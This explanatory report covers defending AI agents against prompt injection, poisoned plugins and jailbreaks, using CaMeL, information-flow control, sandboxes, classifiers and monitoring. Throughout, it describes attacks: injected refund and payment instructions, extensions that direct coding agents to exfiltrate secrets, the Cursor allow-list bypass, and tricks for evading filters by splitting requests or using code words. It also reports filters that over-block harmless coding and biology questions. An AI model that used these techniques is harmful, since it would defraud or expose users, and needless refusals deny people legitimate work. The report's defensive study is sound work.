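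Even a careful user could fall victim, because Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. When the marketplace approved a new version of a plugin, the agent would download the plugin again and could receive the attacker's code without the user doing anything. An attacker could publish a useful plugin and wait, or take over the repository of a plugin that people already trusted. AIR says it has found 925 skills in use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and that reached 134,000 agents.

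AIR built working attacks against all four agents in May 2026 and told the developers in June. They responded differently:

| Agent | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix by the time AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned; Google has retired the tool and tells users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity |

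GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its site doesn't allow branches or tags that imitate commit identifiers. That protects plugins stored on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Bitbucket allows such names, and so does any server a company runs itself. Under Google's answer, every existing installation of Gemini CLI remains exposed until its user switches.

A marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the mistake happens on the user's computer. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the flaw was real. The firm's first step is to update the agents it uses. It can also keep its own copies of reviewed plugins and have developers install only those copies, so that an outsider's changes to the original repository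 don't affect them.

### The false Claude Code extension

Pinning and review also fail if someone tampers with the place a component comes from. On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attack began when Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, exposed an access key that Cursor had given it. The attacker used the key to copy records of users' coding sessions, some of which contained passwords or keys. These let the attacker into several of Cursor's internal tools, which held more credentials. One of those gave access to the cache that the marketplace served its extensions from, according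 to Cursor's account in Rojas (2026), *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor had noticed the intrusion and replaced exposed credentials, but the attacker already had one that could publish extensions.

The altered extension looked and worked like the real one. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that, as soon as the editor loaded it, the extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer, opened a connection to the attacker's server, and set itself to restart with the computer. It also sent the names, but not the contents, of up to 40 settings that seemed to hold passwords or keys, which would help the attacker decide which computers to search first. On most Windows and Mac computers the attacker could not have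 logged in, because turning on remote login requires administrator rights that the extension lacked. Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because separate scripts kept running.

Phorion, the security firm that found the false version, said it was also on Open VSX, but another researcher disputed this. TecnoAndroid later reported, based on Cursor's investigation, that Open VSX was not affected. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that Anthropic confirmed to Microsoft that its own systems had not been breached.

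Checking the publisher's name would not have exposed the change, because the extension was under Anthropic's real listing. A signature could have exposed it if Anthropic had signed the extension with a key that Cursor didn't hold, and if the editor had checked the signature before running the code. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends a short review period before installing new versions, and even a one-day delay would have been enough here, because the attack lasted less than a day. But a delay also holds back security fixes that arrive as updates, as the fixes for Plugin4Shell did, so Thoughtworks suggests a faster route for urgent ones.

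### When the security tool is the target

Attackers have also targeted the tools that teams use to protect and connect their AI systems. Thoughtworks cites research by the security firm Wiz on a group called TeamPCP, which attacked Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known flaws, and LiteLLM, which passes requests from a company's programs to various language models. In each case, criminals used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems. Such tools are attractive targets because a scanner runs inside many companies' build pipelines and a tool like LiteLLM often holds a company's keys for several model providers.

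Pillar Security describes how an attacker took over a repository belonging to Aqua Security, the company that makes Trivy. A misconfigured build pipeline exposed a powerful access token. In less than 45 minutes, the attacker used it to change the main code branch, delete 97 releases and publish a malicious editor extension. The extension contained code meant to make developers' own AI coding agents collect sensitive information and send it out.

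The deleted releases included their checksums (the hashes users need to verify a download) and their bills of materials. An attacker with the same access could presumably have replaced both with false ones. A firm should save the hashes and bills of materials for the versions it has reviewed somewhere the supplier can't change them. Otherwise, if an attacker replaces both a file and its published hash, the tampered file will pass the firm's check.

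Replacing stolen credentials only works if a company finds all of them. Cline reports that it replaced its tokens for two extension registries on 9 February 2026, and that nobody published a false version on either. The unauthorised release of its coding tool that month went out through npm, a different registry, where the attacker still had a working token.

The firm can limit the damage if its scanner turns malicious. The scanner has to read the code, but it doesn't need the credentials for publishing the connector or the refund assistant's access to the accounts. The pipeline can run the scanner in a separate step without either kind of access, and pass on only its report.

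## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Tests and component checks make a successful attack less likely, but some attacks will still get through. A firm can assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and use ordinary code to limit what the model can then do. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) treats the model as an untrusted writer of code, whose output other software must check before anything runs it.

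### Fewer permissions

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. The refund assistant needs to look up payments but not to change suppliers' bank details. Its refund tool can accept only an order number, look up the amount and bank account itself, and reject refunds over 200 euros.

The limits also have to cover repeated payments. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) discusses a test in which a bill tells a banking agent to pay the attacker as well. A list of approved payees stops that payment, but it doesn't stop an instruction to pay an approved company twice. The refund tool should therefore record which charges it has already refunded. With a daily cap of ten refunds of up to 200 euros each, an attacker who goes unnoticed for five days can take at most 10,000 euros.

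Permissions can also shrink during a task. Under the rule that David C quotes, a model that reads someone's text should have no more rights than that person. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a simple way to enforce this, called a fence. Before the agent first reads untrusted content, the software withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could misuse, and it returns them only in a new session. A fenced refund assistant would be safe but not very useful, because it would lose its payment tool before it could read the emails and learn which refunds to pay.

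### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models, so that the one with the tools never receives the untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that adds software to track where each piece of data came from.

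Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to refund every delivery charge that suppliers in the inbox have paid twice. Drawing on the descriptions by TechSpot and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. **Plan.** One model, the planner, sees the clerk's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
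2. **Read.** When the program needs something from an email, it passes the email to another model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
3. **Track.** An interpreter, the conventional software that runs the program, attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may see it.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the labels. It can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

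The planner's program might look like this:

```
for email in inbox.new():
    order = reader("Which order number does this email give?", email)
    charge = accounts.find_double_charge(order)
    if charge:
        refund(order, charge.amount, accounts.bank_account(order))
```

Suppose one email contains hidden text that orders a payment of 900 euros to a new account. The reader may well be fooled, but it can't pay anyone. The program uses the reader's answer only as an order number, and "pay 900 euros" matches no order. The planner never receives the hidden text, so it doesn't add a payment to the program.

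The attacker can still make the reader return a competitor's order number, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. The policy therefore has to check that the order belongs to the supplier who sent the email.

That policy is hard to write because the interpreter labels the order number as untrusted, and everything the program looks up with it inherits the label. A rule against refunds based on untrusted data would therefore block every refund, including those that suppliers are owed. The developer needs a narrow exception that allows an order number from an email if the order belongs to the sender, the accounts show two payments, and the money goes to the account on file.

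### What the protection costs

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the simulated office used in the tests of twelve defences, but it also prevents much of the legitimate work. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against the undefended agent and 0.2% against CaMeL. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed 82.7% of its tasks and CaMeL completed 38.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result, with no successes in 629 attacks and 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed.

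Both papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, which had to be adapted or configured for their tests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in the original evaluations of CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, at up to 30%. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, nobody was available to approve blocked actions, so a task that needed one simple confirmation counted as a failure.

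Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of CaMeL's policies on task completion from the effect of dividing the work between two models. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policy checks off and then on. Turning the checks on reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with another model. The test used only 16 different tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most of the drop in task completion under CaMeL seems to come from the policies.

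The same runs suggest that most of the protection comes from the division into planner and reader. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the planner's program would never call. These results don't show that a firm can do without policies, because AgentDojo is older than CaMeL and its attacks don't target CaMeL's weak points.

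### What CaMeL does not prevent

An attacker can still put false content into the values a program uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a reader that receives an email and private notes and drafts a reply. An instruction in the email can make the reader copy the notes into its draft, which the program then sends. Labels can stop this leak, because a draft based on private notes counts as private, but they can't stop a false report from the reader to the clerk that a supplier's claim is well documented.

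Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and pay as it instructs. If an attacker replaces the file, the malicious payment looks exactly like the requested one. Garby and colleagues found that their own system also failed on this case, and that CaMeL's developers had excluded it from their threat model. Blocking the attack would mean refusing every payment based on a file. The refund assistant has the same problem with claims for broken pallets, since the only evidence is the claimant's own account.

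The tracking itself can have gaps. Suppose a program marks every supplier as large and then removes the mark from those with a turnover below a million euros. Turnover is secret, so the mark should be too. But CaMeL updates the mark's label only if the removal runs. It doesn't run for a large supplier, so the mark still counts as public and a later step can send it to an outsider. An attacker would struggle to get the planner to write such a program, because the planner never reads the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues proved mathematically that their system, Randori, has no gaps of this kind.

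CaMeL doesn't protect against a dishonest clerk, a malicious tool or an honest mistake by the planner, because it trusts all three.

### Six designs for different tasks

Many products don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. All six give up on building an agent that can do any task.

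| Design | How the refund assistant could use it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a clerk's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the data, though the assistant can't handle unforeseen requests |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it opens an email | Change what goes into a step, such as the text of a reply |
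| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only yes or no, and ordinary code counts the answers | Get a wrong answer about their own email |
| Dual LLM | The planner passes the reader's answers on without seeing them | Put false content into those answers |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | The same |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a supplier's question into a database query, and the software deletes the question before the model writes its answer | Ask about someone else's order, unless the database checks who is asking |

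Developers can combine these designs. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent whose reader must give every answer in a fixed format. A reader that can return only an eight-digit number cannot pass on an instruction, although the number can still be wrong.

The right choice depends on how much untrusted text must influence the next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant's choice of actions should depend on such text, so a fixed plan takes away little of its usefulness. An agent that repairs software is a harder case because it often can't know which file to change until it has read several others.

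### Following data through an agent

Researchers have since tried to keep CaMeL's protection while losing less of the agent's usefulness. Most of this work builds on information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that labels data and uses the labels to restrict where it can go.

A value inherits the restrictions on everything it depends on, so it is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Kolluri and colleagues use two rules that they say cover most practical cases. An agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule would stop the refund assistant from emailing a competitor's prices to a supplier, even though the assistant has all three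 parts of the lethal trifecta.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that these systems should be judged by how often they have to ask a person for approval. They compared four agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini and counted the approvals each needed across the tasks it completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
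| Asks only when labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the planner the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia does better because the planner can look for a way to do the task that needs no approval. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. No attack succeeded in these tests, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would reject every malicious action.

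Randori compromises differently by letting its planner decide, before seeing any outside data, that the program can rely on certain untrusted values. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, twice CaMeL's share. Across three models, two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both in the task that tells the agent to follow payment instructions in a file.

Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, works with agents whose code the firm can't change. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and monitors what crosses the boundary, so it checks a command hidden in a script as closely as an ordinary tool call. Kairos can allow an action, refuse it or hold it. While it holds a file change, the agent keeps working on a private copy. For example, a coding agent might follow an online guide and install a small script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the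 project. The script might be harmless, so Kairos holds it instead of refusing it. If the script then runs and tries to send out a secret key, Kairos blocks the transfer and discards the script.

On AgentDojo, attacks on Kairos succeeded 2.7% of the time, and it completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the undefended agent. Kairos doesn't combine this completion rate with protection as strong as CaMeL's, because a language model decides on most of the held actions and has to read some of the attacker's text to do so. When Hempel and colleagues configured Kairos to refuse everything its rules didn't cover, it completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Attacks that another model had rewritten over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. They call the 8.8% a lower bound, because a real attacker might know how the system works. The benchmarks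 also simulate their tools, so these tests measured the decisions and not the virtual machine.

### Command lists and sandboxes

Coding agents need a different kind of limit, because they run commands on a developer's computer. Many let the developer keep an allow-list of commands that the agent may run without asking. A flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, let attackers get around its allow-list (CVE-2026-22708).

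The allow-list covered programs, but a few commands built into the shell, the software that interprets typed commands, ran without a check. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use these commands through prompt injection to change settings that trusted commands depend on. A harmless command that the developer had approved would then run the attacker's code. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that the attack worked even when the allow-list was empty, because the developer would still approve such an ordinary command when asked.

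Pillar Security reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3 in January 2026. In MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation at the time of its assessment. Cursor's documentation now describes the allow-list as a best effort. Pillar wants the industry to drop such lists and let agents run commands freely only in isolated environments. An allow-list checks a command's name, but what the command does also depends on settings and files that an agent can change.

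A sandbox limits what any command can reach, whatever its name. Docker (2026), which sells sandboxes for coding agents, used the Cursor flaw to argue for them. In its product, each agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own files and a network that blocks everything by default. The attack would still run there, but it would not find the developer's private keys or personal files. As @IT reports, Docker also lists what remains within reach:

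- **The project folder.** By default, the agent works on the developer's real files. It can plant a script that the developer's own tools run later, outside the sandbox, and the usual list of changes may not show it.
- **Borrowed credentials.** The agent can't copy the key that gives access to the code repository, but it can use the key while it is running.
- **Permitted destinations.** A network that blocks everything except a long list of sites is closer to an open network than it looks.
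- **Shared skills.** An altered skill can affect other sandboxes that load it.

The firm can close the first gap by giving the agent its own copy of the project and reviewing the changes it returns. Pillar has also described ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding agents, using files that a program outside the sandbox later trusted.

A sandbox would do little to stop the refund assistant from issuing false refunds. The firm deliberately gave the assistant a payment tool, and a false refund uses the same connection as a genuine one.

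### When a person has to approve

All these systems pass some decisions to a person, who may not look closely. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people shown too many security prompts start approving them without thinking. Suppose the refund assistant asks a clerk to approve 100 refunds a day, and one request a month is fraudulent. In a month of 20 working days, the clerk would be right to approve 1,999 of 2,000 requests, and would soon expect the next one to be legitimate.

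The clerk is more likely to catch a bad refund if the firm asks for approval less often. If ordinary code can confirm 90 of the 100 refunds against the accounts, the clerk has time to read the other ten. Each request should also include any reason for suspicion, such as "only the supplier's email supports this claim", because the clerk can't see one in "refund 180 euros?" alone. The software should write this explanation from the labels, because a deceived model could write a misleading one.

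Even an attentive person can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in invisible characters.

### A permission check for every change

Developers could manage these limits in the same way they manage code. The central piece would be a permission manifest, a file that states what an agent may read and do. For the refund assistant, it might say:

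```
reads:
  supplier_email:   untrusted
  payment_records:  private
actions:
  refund:  account on file, at most 200 euros, once per charge
  reply:   draft only, a clerk sends it
network:   none
```

When a developer edits this file, the build pipeline compares the new version with the old one and looks for dangerous combinations. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) discusses the rule of thumb that an agent shouldn't combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate with outsiders, unless a person supervises it. Suppose a developer changes "draft only" to "send" because the clerks complain about the extra work. This small edit completes the lethal trifecta. The check would block the merge, list the three entries responsible, and suggest removing one or adding a rule about who may receive which data.

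This check needs no language model and takes seconds. It depends on an accurate manifest, so the software that runs the agent should grant permissions directly from the same file. Otherwise a developer could add a tool in the code and forget to declare it. The labels also have to be accurate. mbgsec doubts that a firm could reliably filter code by its author, since most programmers don't sign their changes. Attackers can also forge an email's sender.

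Few developers will want to write policies from scratch, so the tool should include a library of them. The simplest entries could resemble the examples in teaching slides from UT Austin, which allow a coding agent to read project files but require approval before it installs a package or publishes code. For business tools, the library could offer tested rules such as "pay only to an account on file" or "send data only to people who may read it".

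A reusable policy can fail when a tool differs slightly from what the policy's writer expected. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check that inspected a field called "recipient". AgentDojo's email tool has fields called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them. A policy library should therefore refuse any tool call with a field it doesn't recognise.

The pipeline can test for such mistakes without fooling a model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if an attack had already succeeded, and records whether the surrounding software stops it. The team can run this test on every change because it doesn't depend on finding the right wording for an attack. If an inserted call to refund the same charge twice goes through, the policy is wrong, however well the model resists malicious emails.

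### Whether the agent is still useful

Strict limits can prevent an agent from completing most of its tasks. In *The Same Zero*, a defence that chooses the permitted tools before the task begins stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. Only 4.3% of the attacks had succeeded against the undefended agent, so most firms would reject this defence.

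These limits hinder open-ended work most. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks where each step depends on what the last one revealed. CaMeL has to set its program in advance, so Hempel and colleagues left it out of their comparison on this benchmark. In that comparison, attacks on Kairos succeeded 1.7% of the time, but it completed 37.1% of tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% reported for an undefended agent.

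Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons favour the undefended agent, because they assume it may act without approval. Companies rarely allow this for important actions. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues, information-flow control and a planner that knew the rules more than doubled the share of tasks an agent completed without any approval. If a firm already makes a clerk approve every refund, these limits can let the assistant do more on its own.

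The firm can also set different limits for different tasks. The assistant can refund double charges without a clerk, because ordinary code checks them against the accounts. For broken pallets, the firm could require a clerk, or let the assistant pay up to 50 euros per claim, at most three times a month per supplier. With those limits, a dishonest supplier could take at most 150 euros a month, which may be less than the clerk's time would cost.

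## Filters, monitoring and repair after release

The limits on the refund assistant cap what a dishonest supplier can take, but they don't detect attempts. After release, the firm can add filters that stop some attacks before they reach the model or the accounts. It also needs logs of attempted attacks and a way to repair the weaknesses that attackers find.

### Where filters sit

The firm could use one filter to check each supplier's email before the model reads it, and another to check each reply and tool request before the software acts on it. The email filter acts first, but it has to predict what the email will make the model do. The second filter can check the action the model requests, but a request to refund order 10482 looks the same whether or not the supplier is owed the money.

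The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes several kinds of filter, which differ in cost and delay.

| Filter | How it works | Cost and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Search text or code for fixed patterns | Very low | Miss anything that depends on context |
| Probe | Reads the model's internal numbers while it works | Almost none | Usually needs retraining for each new model version |
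| Trained classifier | A language model trained to recognise forbidden content | Moderate | Takes longer to develop |
| Prompted model | A general language model, asked whether a text is harmful | High | Attackers can split a request into harmless-looking steps |
| Human reviewer | Reads what the other filters flag | Very high | Can't keep up with large volumes, and sees private data |

A firm that rents its model from a provider normally can't see these internal numbers, so it has to rely on the provider's probes and add its own filters around the model.

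A filter that reads only one side of a conversation misses many attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two ways testers got past Anthropic's earlier filters. They scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble it, or they had the model answer in code words that a filter couldn't interpret from the answer alone. Anthropic replaced its input filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It checks the answer in batches while the model is writing, so it can stop the answer partway through.

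### How developers train a filter

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask for. A language model writes many examples of both kinds of request, and the developer trains the filters on them. When a new danger appears, the developer can extend the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

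The filter gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. Anthropic set this threshold in its tests so that a filter blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

A probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results, much like the simple program that tells a 3 from a 7. It needs about 377,000 calculations per token on a mid-sized open model, while even a small separate filter model needs about 8 billion. Anthropic trains its probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word is less likely to set it off. Its latest published system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier:

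$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination worked better than either filter alone, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. But Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, warns that probes make a system's defences less independent, because they all rely on the same internal numbers. His warning appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to an interview with him.

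### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a filter checks a million inputs a day, 100 of which are attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If q is the share of inputs that are attacks, t the share of attacks that the filter catches and f the share of harmless inputs that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

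$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{t\,q}{t\,q+f\,(1-q)}$$

Here, about 0.9% of alarms, or one in 112, are real. For half of them to be real, the filter would have to flag no more than about one harmless input in 11,000.

At two minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take 336 hours, the work of 42 full-time staff. The developer can send the flagged inputs to a slower and more accurate check. If this check also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, it leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, which one person can review in six hours. The slower check runs on only 1% of the traffic. But the two checks together miss 19 attacks, while the first alone missed 10, and the slower check is likely to flag a larger share of the harmless inputs that the first has already flagged. If it flags 10% of them, 1,000 false alarms remain.

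The first check can flag inputs more readily when it only passes them to a slower check and blocks nothing itself. If it catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless inputs, the slower check ends up with 89 true alarms and 500 false ones.

The refund assistant handles far less traffic. With 1,000 emails a day and the same rates, a single filter raises about ten false alarms a day and a true one every 11 days. A clerk can easily read ten flagged emails a day, but will read about 111 harmless ones for each attack and may no longer be reading closely when an attack arrives.

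### What the latest constitutional classifiers achieve

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic staff published in January 2026, describes a filter in which a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier. Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how often it would refuse. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

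Anthropic also paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it worked on at least six of the questions and produced at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Running cost (first design = 100) |
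|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers, from 2025, added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. If the first design in the table added about as much, the newest adds less than 1%.

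There is weaker evidence that the newest design is also harder to break. If it were no better than the first design, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed some questions and payments between rounds. Still, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design, and no attack worked on all eight questions.

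Skilled attackers can do better than paid volunteers. A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal attacks against the third design.

Anthropic's testers tried to extract dangerous knowledge, so their results may not carry over to the refund assistant. Gleave worked on robustness for a decade and long doubted anyone would solve it. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed help with something harmful, because the model has to understand the purpose and cooperate for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. A fraudulent refund takes only one short tool request. Most of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past the prompt injection filters they tested.

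### Four models, one set of attacks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards of different developers under the same conditions. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

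The researchers used 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each attack first had to work on half of a small sample in a field, then on half of a larger one. It then counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in that field. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July.

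| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that jailbreaking Fable 5 or Sol with the same method would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all. The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The post also claims that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every field, but the technical report requires success in only one field and found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

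The automated judge counted an answer as a success only if three checks agreed that it was helpful, relevant and detailed enough, and it missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers found in a sample. At that rate, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the judge's count.

None of the 1,000 random combinations tested succeeded, but by the rule of three, up to about three in 1,000 could still work. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so there could be hundreds of thousands of working ones that the test missed. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they considered too expensive to run at this scale. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the OpenAI and Anthropic models. He and his colleagues at FAR.AI have a working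 relationship with Anthropic, one of the companies they rank. Anthropic thanks FAR.AI for testing versions of its classifiers.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art protection, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Version 1.0 covers only fixed attacks, and a model that passes may still be insecure. The standard lets developers choose their methods. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including input and output filters, probes, and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning before the model answers. Gleave would choose the reasoning monitor if he could have only one layer, because even a jailbroken model tends to spell out the harm it is about to do.

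FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but it doesn't seem to have published newer results. In the July results, two developers had working protection in production, so it's hard to blame the weaker scores on the state of the technology.

### What wrongly blocked requests cost

Developers can make a filter safer by having it also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the filter treated the request as a biology question and the system passed it to an Opus model.

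A wide margin is a bigger drawback in programming. Gleave points out that a rootkit, which hides an intruder on a computer, isn't very different from an ordinary driver, and that AI companies earn much of their money from coding agents. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Filters can also hinder defenders. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face because closed models refused to help.

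A provider's filter that silently weakens some answers also makes testing harder, because a firm can't tell whether a bad result comes from the model, the filter or the firm's own instructions. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company made them visible after complaints and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Visible refusals help the firm, but they also help attackers see which attempts to revise.

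### What to log

Filters judge one exchange at a time, and an attack may become obvious only over several. For each task, the refund assistant's log should therefore record:

- the versions of the model, its instructions and the filters
- the email or other text that the assistant read
- every tool request, with its details and whether the software allowed it
- the filters' scores, including those just below the threshold
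- what the clerk decided, and whether the refund later turned out to be wrong

Refused tool requests are especially useful to monitor because a series of them can show that someone is working out the rules. Suppose a supplier sends three emails, and each gets the assistant to request a refund that the refund tool rejects. The first request is for a refund to a new bank account, the second is for 900 euros, which is above the limit, and the third is for a second refund for the same charge.

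Such a pattern rarely arises by chance. If one ordinary email in 1,000 leads to a refused request, a supplier who sends ten emails a week will cause three or more refusals in the same week about once every eight million weeks. With 10,000 suppliers, that is one false alarm every 16 years. False alarms will be more frequent in practice, because honest mistakes come in clusters. A supplier with faulty software, for example, may send the wrong order number every day. Even so, a clerk can look into a few such cases a month, which is much less work than reading everything an email filter flags.

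Attackers can avoid leaving this trail by practising on their own subscription or spreading their attempts across many addresses. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend slowing down repeated queries and looking for unusual patterns, but both measures work best when the attacker stays on one account. Gleave thinks banning accounts does little because resellers supply new ones cheaply. He suggests a minimum deposit, which makes new accounts expensive without requiring proof of identity. A false claim about a broken pallet also leaves no trail, because it breaks no rule that the software could enforce.

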